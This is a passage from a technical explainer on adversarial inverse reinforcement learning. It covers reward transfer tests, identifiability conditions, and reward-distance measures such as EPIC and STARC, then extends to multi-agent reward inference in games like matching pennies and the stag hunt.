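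At the junction, GAIL's discriminator would also have log odds of 0.47 and −0.92 while the policy was still choosing evenly. Once the policy matched the demonstrations, both would be zero. That is a constant reward, which fits any behaviour, so GAIL ends with only a policy. AIRL's discriminator also ends at 1/2, but its formula separates the score f from the policy's own probability, so f is still available after training.

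### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where any action taken in state 0 earned a reward of 1. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when the reward could also depend on the action. Under a new transition rule, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the other led to behaviour barely better than acting at random. Randomly drawn transitions usually involve chance, and if these did, the state-only reward's success went beyond what the theorem guarantees.

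In two harder tests, the experimenters changed something between training and testing. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and they moved the opening in the wall from one side to the other. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| What the learner carried over | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
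|---|---|---|
| True reward, for comparison | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-path method, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Whole-path method, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL nearly matched the true reward, while the GAIL policy and the rewards that depended on actions sent the point along the old route, which was now blocked. With state-only AIRL, the disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. No other method moved the ant forward, but state-only AIRL's score of 130.3 was only 41% of the score achieved with the true reward.

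When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL had no such lead. Each method received 50 demonstrations on four standard control tasks:

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| AIRL, state and action | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
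| Whole-path method | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Random actions | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

Fu and colleagues took the near tie with GAIL as evidence against the common belief that inferring a reward is an indirect and inefficient way to imitate. In the same table, the state-only restriction halved the score on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, so an engineer who only needs imitation is better off without it.

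### What later work found

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attributed the disabled ant's modest score to the state-only reward. The true reward in running tasks penalizes actions that apply large joint forces, and a reward that depends only on the state cannot express this penalty. When they repeated the test, state-only AIRL scored 175.5 against 432.7 for the true reward, again 41% of the true-reward score, and the ant moved so violently that it sometimes flipped over. Their own method scored 348.4. It lets the reward depend on actions and ties the shaping term to *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next.

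Other researchers had trouble getting AIRL to work. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) rebuilt it around a newer reinforcement learning algorithm and tuned it at length. With up to 16 demonstrations, their version reached 19% of the demonstrator's score on the half-cheetah and at most 1% on three other running and hopping tasks. The state-only restriction can't fully explain these low scores, because maximum-entropy IRL and their own method had the same restriction and reached between 54% and 98%. The AIRL algorithm's instructions allow "any policy optimization method", but AIRL doesn't seem to work well with all of them.

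Ni and colleagues also criticise adversarial training in general for producing a reward that keeps changing with the policy and cannot train a new policy from scratch. Fu and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem, in which the reward can lose the signal it gave earlier policies and end up fitting only the latest one. They partly addressed it by training the discriminator on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

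*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent test, and it used human demonstrators. It applied several methods to learn rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. It then froze each reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and measured how often the agent reached its destination on voyages by ships not in the training data.

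| Frozen reward | Share of voyages that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| AIRL with the split, state-only g | 0.81 |
| GAIL's discriminator as a stand-in reward | 0.62 |
| AIRL without the split | 0.59 |
| Linear maximum-entropy IRL | 0.175 |
| No reward, random moves | 0.09 |

The split made a large difference here, even though the true motives of ships' captains surely do not satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly. Agents trained on the linear reward learned to loiter in high-reward waters instead of reaching their destinations. GAIL's result is surprising if its discriminator really ends up constant. Training probably stopped before a perfect match, leaving some information in the discriminator, and GAIL's results did vary more between runs (by about 0.11, against 0.06 for AIRL with the split). This test is easier than the disabled-ant test in one respect, because the transition rule was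 the same for the new agents as for the old ones.

Plain imitation predicted a captain's next move better than any of the rewards did, and a sequence model with a memory of the voyage so far predicted it best. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also found that the linear reward gave the most realistic complete routes, even though it was the worst for training new agents. The choice of method therefore depends on what the reward will be used for.

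Two papers depart from AIRL's method. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) computes the reward only at the final stage, and its method performed best or nearly best in most of the maze and robot-kitchen tests. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations under several transition rules instead of relying on a restricted reward. Its method first cycles through the available rules to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then collects demonstrations under whichever rule would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers, but it requires an expert willing and able to perform the same task in several environments.

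## Testing whether the learned reward carries over to new conditions

As in the corridor and cart examples, a learned reward can fit the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly and still fail when conditions change. To test for this, an experimenter trains a new policy on the learned reward under the new conditions and scores that policy with the true reward. The *regret* is the difference between the best possible score and this one, and a reward *transfers* if its regret is small.

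### What the recovery theorem guarantees

Fu and colleagues proved that a learned reward equals the true one up to a constant, and so gives the right policy under every transition rule, if three conditions hold:

- The true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state.
- The learned reward makes the demonstrator's policy optimal in the training environment.
- Chains of links connect all the states. (Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.)

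AIRL's output g matches this reward exactly only if the transitions are also deterministic. When transitions are random, the discriminator's score f is only a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

The links rule out shaping with any potential Φ that varies between states. When both rewards depend only on the state, Φ must be the same for all the states that a given state can lead to, and the links extend this equality to every state in the environment.

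### A van that breaks the linking condition

In an invented example, a van travels between two depots and two shops. At each step it must drive from a depot to either shop or from a shop to either depot. The two shops are linked, and so are the two depots, but no state leads both to a depot and to a shop. Φ can therefore have one value at the depots and another at the shops. With γ = 0.9, Φ = 0 at the depots and Φ = 10 at the shops, shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward at each depot and 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 to the reward at each shop.

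| State | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Depot 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Shop 1 | 2 | −8 |
| Shop 2 | 4 | −6 |

Under either reward, the best plan is to shuttle between depot 2 and shop 2. A Boltzmann-rational driver would also choose each road with the same probability under both, so we cannot distinguish the two rewards from recorded trips, however many we have.

Then the city builds parking bays, so the van can wait. Under the true reward it should wait at shop 2, where it earns a discounted total of 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. A policy trained on the alternative reward waits at depot 2, where it earns only 10 under the true reward. One parking bay at a depot during training would have prevented this, because the van could then have either stayed at that depot or driven to the shops.

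### The rank condition

Two papers from 2024 replace linking with a condition on a matrix P, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another in one step under the demonstrator's policy. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that when γ is close to 1, AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant if the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, where I is the identity matrix and the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The paper gives an example with three states, in which the agent can never leave the first or the third, and the second leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. The states are all linked, but the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) calls the rank condition both necessary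 and sufficient.

The van is a counterexample because its matrix has rank 3, one less than its four states, yet two different rewards fit its policy. The rank of P − I depends only on how many separate parts of the environment the agent can never leave once it enters. The van has one such part and the three-state example has two.

The condition isn't necessary either. Suppose the second state in the three-state example has three deterministic actions, one for each destination, and the demonstrator chooses them equally often. The linking argument then works and the reward is recoverable. If the destination is instead random whatever the agent does, the agent's choices contain no information about the reward. P is the same in both cases because it averages over actions. The example does show a gap in the linking condition, which counts a transition as a link even if the agent has no control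 over it.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also asked whether the rank condition holds in large state spaces when P is unknown. They treated each row of P as a random draw, with every way of dividing the probability among the next states equally likely. They proved that, with high probability, P − I has exactly one zero singular value, so its rank is n − 1 for n states, and the other singular values lie within a distance of order n^(−1/4) from 1. Results from simulations with 900 and 2,500 states were consistent with this. When they added barriers to a maze by setting some entries of P to zero, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers widened.

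They conclude that AIRL's framework is sound and that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it, but their evidence is weak. In their random model, almost any state can lead to any other in one step, whereas a robot in a maze can reach only neighbouring cells, so nearly all the entries in its transition matrix are zero. The van example also shows that an environment can meet the rank condition without determining the reward.

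### Which algorithm trains the policy

The experiments in both papers are more useful than the rank condition. They compare two algorithms for training AIRL's policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from data the current policy has just collected. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old data and adds a bonus for random actions.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that SAC worked better than PPO for imitation. It learned faster and came close to the expert's score on four simulated swimming, hopping, walking and running tasks. This conflicts with the very low scores that Ni and colleagues got from their rebuilt AIRL. Zhang, Liu and colleagues updated the policy several times for each discriminator update, to stop the discriminator from overfitting. They also used a buffer of a million recorded steps, while Ni and colleagues used at most 16 demonstrations. Either difference could explain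 the conflict.

The ranking reversed for transfer. The researchers ran three tests with altered mazes and two with an altered ant, whose legs they either disabled or doubled in length. In all five tests, using SAC to train a new policy on a reward learned with PPO gave results close to those from the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

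The two papers give different reasons. The first attributes the result to SAC's bonus, which in the paper's derivation adds a term to the recovered reward that depends on the old environment. But the derivation applies the bonus to the learner and not to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator maximises the same bonus, as AIRL assumes, the extra term cancels. The second paper attributes the result to the reuse of old data, which makes the updates noisier. Testing an algorithm that reuses data but has no bonus could distinguish the two explanations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried one, TD3, but its gradients vanished during imitation.

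### Demonstrations from several environments

Watching the demonstrator under more than one transition rule can also narrow down the reward. In the cart example, the demonstrator switches to button b after the electrician swaps the wires, and the shaped reward can't explain that switch.

In general, each environment leaves one unknown potential per state, but different environments allow different shapings. In 2022 Rolland and colleagues gave a test for whether two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The test puts the possible shapings of both environments side by side in one matrix with 2n columns, where n is the number of states. If the matrix has rank 2n − 1, the two environments are enough, because they share only constant shapings. This rank condition differs from the one for AIRL, and it also covers rewards that depend on actions.

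But this guarantee assumes that the learner knows both demonstrators' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that it fails when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. The paper's example has two states, A and B, with a true reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. In the first environment, the agent's next state is A with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in A raises it by a small amount β.

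Both environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. But the agent's actions have almost no effect, so it behaves almost at random, and the negative of the true reward explains its behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does. At β = 0.01, the agent takes the special action about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under its negative. A learner would need tens of thousands of observed choices to detect the difference. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on the negative reward has a regret of about 4.81, where the maximum discounted total under the true reward is 10. The linking condition has a similar weakness, since even a transition with a one-in-a-million probability counts as a link.

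Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ between the two environments' sets of shapings. (Formally it is the second "principal angle", because the first is always zero.) Their bound on the regret in any new environment is

regret ≤ ε / (c sin²(θ/2))

Here ε measures how far the demonstrators are from optimal under the learned reward, and c is a constant that depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. With the usual entropy bonus, c can be extremely small, so the formula is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting actual regret. A reward learned in a single environment also provably transfers, with some error, to environments that are similar enough.

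One experiment used a gridworld where one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the rewards learned under them transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls.

### Choosing the environments

An engineer who can choose where to collect demonstrations should look for environments that reveal different things about the reward. Villin and colleagues automate this choice with a method that cycles through the available environments during a warm-up phase, then actively picks the most informative one. They prove that after the warm-up phase, regret across these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations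 are collected, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

With 100 random mazes to choose from, the active rule without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were all walled off. The demonstrator wandered at random in these, which showed that the other cells all had the same reward.

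In another experiment, the learners received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, some similar to each other and some not. Villin and colleagues then measured the worst regret over 1,000 unseen environments:

| Method | Worst regret (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the environments | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 20.01 |
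| IRL, one environment | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 96.06 |

Inferring a reward from a single environment gave worse results here than copying the behaviour, which shows that a learned reward does not always transfer better than a cloned policy. The result doesn't count against AIRL's state-only version, because this IRL method allowed rewards to depend on actions. The warm-up, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse. All of these experiments used small environments in which the learner knew how randomly the demonstrator acted.

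### Retraining from scratch

The simplest test of a learned reward is to freeze it, discard the policy that AIRL trained alongside it, and train a new policy from scratch. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) did this in the maze that Fu and colleagues used. The returns below are averages over nine runs, and higher is better. The distance column uses a measure explained in the next subsection, on which 0 means equivalent and 1 means opposite.

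| Reward | Distance from true reward | AIRL's own policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from comparisons of trajectories | 0.06 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policy did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on AIRL's rewards failed even before the wall moved. Fu and colleagues had reported near-optimal transfer for state-only AIRL in the same kind of maze. Gleave and colleagues suspect that the learned reward was accurate only for the steps that AIRL's final policy takes, and a new policy starts by taking very different ones. The training algorithm probably isn't the whole explanation, because it worked well on the true reward.

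A retrained policy can also pass the test when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose the demonstrator prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The new policy will go to A and look correct as long as A is reachable. If A becomes unreachable, the policy will choose C, the demonstrator's least preferred option.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the rewards directly, where the true one is known. Their measure, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R with

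C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The expectation E averages over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′) and R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the change cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have distance 0, and uncorrelated rewards have distance 0.71.

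For a reward that depends only on the state, the adjustment leaves γ times the difference between R(s′) and the average reward, so we can correlate the two columns of the van's table directly. If all four states count equally, ρ ≈ −0.79 and the EPIC distance is about 0.95, a difference that no behaviour in the training environment could reveal.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret is at most 16K‖R‖ / (1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K is large if the optimal policies often use transitions that are rare in the chosen set. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 160K‖R‖, so only a very small distance gives a useful guarantee.

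The EPIC distance also depends on which transitions are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except for a larger payoff near a spot far from the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from random exploration and 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, although policies trained on it failed badly. A mixture of the two sources gave 0.40, because it included trips around the wall followed by random wandering.

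*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike those in its training data, where the reward is unreliable. EPIC's bound also depends on the size of the reward values, which can be large even when the best and worst policies earn similar totals. In that case, the bound gives little information.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, address this second weakness with a family of distances that depend on the environment's transitions. They prove that a STARC distance is small exactly when the worst-case regret is small relative to the range of possible returns. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for the 2022 dynamics-aware distance. The STARC distance between the van's two rewards is zero in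 the training environment but positive once the van can wait, so engineers should compute it for the environment where they will use the reward.

### A test procedure

1. Train new policies from scratch in the original environment, some on the learned reward and some on the true one, with the same algorithm and several random seeds.
2. Change the transitions so that the old behaviour no longer works, and train again on both rewards. Run a cloned policy as well, to check that the change is large enough to matter.
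3. Compute the EPIC distance over a mixture of expert and random transitions, and a STARC distance for the new environment.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, same environment | The reward can train a policy from scratch here, but it may still be wrong elsewhere, like the van's | If the true reward trains well, the learned reward is wrong or hard to optimise; if it doesn't, the algorithm may be at fault |
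| Retraining, changed environment | The reward works for this particular change | If the reward passed the first test and the true reward trains well here, the learned reward probably depends on the old transitions |
| EPIC distance | The rewards nearly agree on the transitions included | The rewards differ somewhere, perhaps only on transitions that never happen |
| STARC distance | The rewards rank policies almost identically in this environment | The learned reward prefers some policy that is clearly worse by the true reward |

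When the true reward is unknown, as it usually is outside benchmarks, an engineer can collect a few demonstrations in the changed environment, keep them out of training, and check whether the retrained policy behaves like the demonstrator there. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, reasoning that a reward is more likely to be correct if several methods agree on it. This works best if the methods make different assumptions about the demonstrator, because methods that share a wrong assumption may agree on a wrong reward.

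## Inferring the rewards of several interacting agents

The methods so far treat everything around the demonstrator as a fixed environment, including any other people. This can be reasonable when there are many of them. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the example of a stock market with many traders, whose actions largely cancel out, so an observer can treat all but one of them as random background. In a market with a few dominant traders, each has to anticipate the others. A sale might then reflect the seller's own goals or its guess about a rival's next move, and a single-agent method would attribute the sale to the seller's reward in either case.

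### Replacing the optimum with an equilibrium

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 if the coins match, player 2 earns 1 if they differ, and the loser earns 0. Player 1 has no best action, because heads is right only if player 2 shows heads. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. (The full name for an equilibrium of the kind defined earlier is a *Nash equilibrium*.)

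Multi-agent IRL therefore looks for rewards under which the observed policies form an equilibrium. This assumes something about every player at once, so one player's mistakes can distort the whole result. Suppose player 2 carelessly shows heads 70% of the time, and player 1 notices and always shows heads. In a Nash equilibrium, a player mixes two actions only if both give the same expected reward. An observer who assumes the players are in equilibrium would therefore conclude that player 2 does not mind being matched on heads.

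The observer must also choose which kind of equilibrium to assume. In a correlated equilibrium, for example, the players coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Lin and colleagues study five kinds for two-player games, each of which leads to a different inverse problem. They say that the observer must know in advance which kind applies, because the players' actions do not reveal it.

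A Nash equilibrium also rules out mistakes. Bergerson's (2021) review, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found it ill-suited to human behaviour and reported more success with looser models. One of these is the *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player makes Boltzmann-rational choices given how the others behave on average. Another drops equilibrium and assumes that each player reasons only a few steps ahead about what the others will do.

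### Multi-agent AIRL

To extend AIRL to games, Yu and colleagues needed the probability of a joint recording under given rewards. A quantal response equilibrium does not supply this directly, because its definition lists conditions that the policies must meet without saying how to construct them. They therefore defined a new kind, the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*, by a procedure. For a game with a single move, it works as follows:

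1. Give each player any action.
2. Let player 1 redraw its action with Boltzmann probabilities, given the others' current actions.
3. Let each of the other players do the same in turn.
4. Repeat many times. The long-run share of each combination of actions is the equilibrium.

In a Markov game, the procedure runs at every state, working backwards from the last time step, with long-run values in place of payoffs.

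In the stag hunt, two hunters earn 2 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare earns 1 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter earns 0. At β = 4, each hunter copies the other's current choice with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.98. In the long run, both hunt stag about 49% of the time, both hunt hare 49%, and they choose differently the remaining 2%.

Yu and colleagues assume that the demonstrators' policies form a unique equilibrium of this kind. The order in which players take turns does not affect the result when they share a reward, but it can when their interests conflict. In matching pennies with β = 1, the player who moves last wins 73% of the time, so the coins match in 73% of cases if player 1 moves last and in 27% if player 2 does. The equilibrium in such games is unique only for a fixed order, and players who reveal their coins simultaneously have no order. Yu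 and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting players' choice probabilities may not be exactly consistent with each other, and cite work showing that the mismatch is small when an algorithm learns the probabilities from enough data.

The procedure gives no formula for the joint probability of the players' actions. Yu and colleagues replace it with a *pseudolikelihood*, the product of each player's probability given the others' actions. For two hunters who both chose stag, the pseudolikelihood is 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96, far from the true joint probability of 0.49. They prove that the maximiser of the pseudolikelihood still approaches the maximiser of the true joint probability as the number of demonstrations grows. Each factor contains only one player's reward, so the problem splits into one part per player.

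Each player i then has its own discriminator, with the same form as in single-agent AIRL but using that player's policy π_i. Its score again splits into a reward g_i and a shaping term. Training alternates as before, except that all the policies run together. The algorithm is not given information about which players are allies and which are rivals.

It departs from the theory in two ways. First, each policy π_i depends only on the state, whereas in the equilibrium each player responds to the others' actual choices. If two such policies each chose stag half the time, they would miscoordinate in half of the hunts instead of 2%. Second, g_i in the published algorithm depends only on the state and the player's own action, so it cannot represent matching pennies, where the payoff depends on both coins.

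Neither limit mattered much in the original tests, where agents moved around a simulated two-dimensional space and their rewards depended mostly on positions. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true rewards, and the learner received 200 episodes of 50 steps each. Yu and colleagues compared their method with a multi-agent version of GAIL on two cooperative tasks. In one, three agents spread out to reach three landmarks. In the other, a speaker guided a listener to the right landmark.

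| Policies | Navigation return | Communication return |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | −43.2 | −12.71 |
| Multi-agent AIRL | −47.5 | −12.73 |
| Multi-agent GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 |
| Random | −391.3 | −125.8 |

The difference on the communication task is far smaller than the variation between runs (about 1.6). In a competitive task, one agent headed for a target while an adversary tried to guess the target and block the way. The linear correlation between learned and true rewards, averaged over the two players, was 0.694 for multi-agent AIRL and 0.445 for multi-agent GAIL. During training on the navigation task, multi-agent AIRL's correlation stayed high, while multi-agent GAIL's started high and then fell sharply, as one would expect of a discriminator that approaches a constant.

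These tests compared rewards and policies in the environment where the agents had trained, so they provide little evidence about transfer to other environments. A correlation of 0.694 also leaves much of the true reward unexplained. Imperfect training may account for some of that gap, but better training could not remove all of it, because many different rewards are consistent with the same equilibrium behaviour.

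### What equilibrium behaviour cannot reveal

Shaping a player's reward leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, so the single-agent ambiguity carries over to games, where there are further ambiguities. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies earns an extra 10 whenever player 2 shows heads:

| Player 1 shows | Original, player 2 heads | Original, player 2 tails | With bonus, player 2 heads | With bonus, player 2 tails |
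|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

With the bonus, heads is still better than tails for player 1 by 1 if player 2 shows heads, and worse by 1 otherwise. Player 1 cannot control the other coin, so its behaviour does not change. Adding any other function of the opponent's action to a player's reward also leaves that player's behaviour unchanged. But the bonus would make player 1 strongly prefer that player 2 show heads. The observer therefore learns nothing about how much each player cares what the other does, which a mediator or a designer of new rules would most want to know.

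In the second example, changing player 1's reward changes only player 2's behaviour. Player 1's payoff for matching on heads rises from 1 to 4, and all other payoffs stay the same. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, heads is now worth 4q to player 1 and tails 1 − q. If one were worth more, player 1 would always show it and player 2 would exploit this, so in equilibrium 4q = 1 − q and q = 1/5. Player 2's payoffs have not changed, so player 1 still makes player 2's options equal by showing heads half the time.

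Someone who watched only player 1 would not notice that its reward had changed. Player 2 plays tails four times as often as heads, so a single-agent method that assumes β = 1 would infer that tails is worth log 4 ≈ 1.39 more to player 2 than heads. But heads and tails each earn player 2 an average of 1/2.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) examines the whole set of *feasible* rewards, those that make the observed policies a Nash equilibrium. It shows that very different games can have the same equilibrium. If an observer sees both hunters choose stag, the only constraint on the rewards is that each hunter does at least as well with stag as with hare when the other hunts stag. The last two columns below are the paper's examples of feasible payoffs, with hunter 1's payoff first.

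| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | Stag hunt | Feasible game A | Feasible game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the real stag hunt, both hunting hare is a second equilibrium. Game A does not have it, and game B has new equilibria in which one hunter chases stag and the other hare. If hunter 2 breaks a spear and can catch only hare, hunter 1 should switch to hare in the real game but stay with stag in both of the others. (Freihaut and Ramponi's general formula for feasible rewards seems to need a correction, because it fixes the payoffs for cases where the other player departs from equilibrium, while their example rightly leaves them free.)

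They consider accepting only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the original game, but an observer would rarely see all the equilibria, and computing even one is intractable in general. They also replace total reward, the usual measure of success, because equilibria of the same game can differ in it. The stag hunt's two pure equilibria, for example, have total rewards of 4 and 2. Their measure, the *Nash imitation gap*, is the most that any player could gain, under the true rewards, by abandoning its learned policy while the others keep theirs. The number of samples in their guarantee grows with the number of joint actions, which is 25 for two players with five actions each and 15,625 for six.

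### What noisy choices restore

If the players choose with Boltzmann noise, their own rewards affect their own behaviour again. Return to the pennies game with a payoff of 4 for matching on heads, and let both players have β = 1. In the quantal response equilibrium, player 1 shows heads 72% of the time and player 2 shows heads 39% of the time. Player 1's log odds of heads are the average advantage of heads over tails:

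0.39 × 4 + 0.61 × (−1) ≈ 0.95

An observer can measure the 0.95 and the 0.39 but cannot recover both the 4 and the −1 from them, because a player who prefers heads by 0.95 whatever the other coin shows would behave identically. Freihaut and Ramponi prove the general result that noisy choices reveal a player's reward for an action only as an average over what the other players do. This average stops being useful when the other players change their behavior. If player 2 began to show only tails, the real player 1 would show heads 27% of the time, while the player who always prefers heads would continue to show it 72% of the time.

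Further assumptions can separate the terms of the average. In one of Freihaut and Ramponi's examples, two hunters have the same payoffs, but one chooses more noisily and hunts stag 78% of the time, while the other does so 89% of the time. The observer knows both noise levels, so the two percentages give two equations. Solving them shows that stag is worth 3 more than hare when the other hunter hunts stag, and 1 less when the other hunts hare.

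Freihaut and Ramponi also adopt noise because, they say, it makes the equilibrium unique. This is true of two-player zero-sum games but not of all games. The stag hunt with β = 4 has three quantal response equilibria, in which both hunters choose stag 2%, 50% or 98% of the time. The inference still works because the Boltzmann equations hold in whichever equilibrium the hunters have reached. But even an observer who knew the correct payoffs could not predict which equilibrium the hunters would reach under new conditions.

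### When zero-sum games have a unique answer

In a zero-sum game, one payoff table describes both players, so both players' choices are evidence about the same payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, assume a quantal response equilibrium with a known β, and payoffs that are a weighted sum of d known features. If the players have m and n actions, the log odds of their choices give m + n − 2 linear equations for the d weights. They show that the weights are unique if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank d.

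Suppose player 2 pays player 1 an amount x when both show heads and y when both show tails, and nothing otherwise. There are two unknowns and, with two actions each, two equations. Let p and q be the players' probabilities of heads, with β = 1:

- Player 1: log(p / (1 − p)) = qx − (1 − q)y
- Player 2: log(q / (1 − q)) = −px + (1 − p)y

With x = 4 and y = 1, player 1 shows heads about 49% of the time and player 2 about 19%. Putting those frequencies into the equations recovers 4 and 1. The equations have a unique solution unless p = q, which happens only when x = y. Both players then show heads half the time whatever the stake, even if it is zero, so the observer cannot infer it.

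The reward can be identified here mainly because the features restrict the form of the payoffs. Without such a restriction, the rank condition always fails. With ten actions each, for example, an unrestricted table has 100 entries, but the players' behaviour gives only 18 equations. Freihaut and Ramponi instead restrict the payoff to the sum of one term for player 1's action and another for player 2's, and show that a zero-sum reward is then identifiable up to a constant. But this form cannot express matching pennies, or any other payoff that depends on the combination of actions.

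When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues compute a set that contains all the feasible weights with high probability. The distance between this set and the true feasible set shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observations. They extend the method to Markov games by solving for the long-run values in each state, then using estimated transitions to subtract the part that comes from later steps.

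*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) built on an earlier version of this work and dropped the assumption that the observer knows β. As with a single agent, doubling the payoffs and halving β leaves behavior unchanged, so the observer must know the overall size of the weights from elsewhere. Given that size, the weights and β are identifiable if and only if the rank condition holds and at least one player does not play uniformly at random. An observer who guesses the size wrong will misjudge the stakes and β but not the relative payoffs. In the pennies example, the observer would still find that heads pays four times as much as tails.

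Both papers assume that the two players have the same β. This is false when an expert plays a beginner, and the inferred ratio between payoffs would then generally be wrong.

### Newer algorithms

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, search for payoffs under which no player can gain by deviating. In the earlier pennies game, with Nash frequencies of 1/2 and 1/5, suppose the observer knows every payoff except x, player 1's payoff for matching on heads. If x were 1, player 1 could gain 0.3 a round by always showing tails. In general, player 1's possible gain is |0.2x − 0.8| / 2, which is zero only at x = 4. The algorithm adjusts the payoffs to reduce the players' total possible gain while a second process looks for more profitable deviations.

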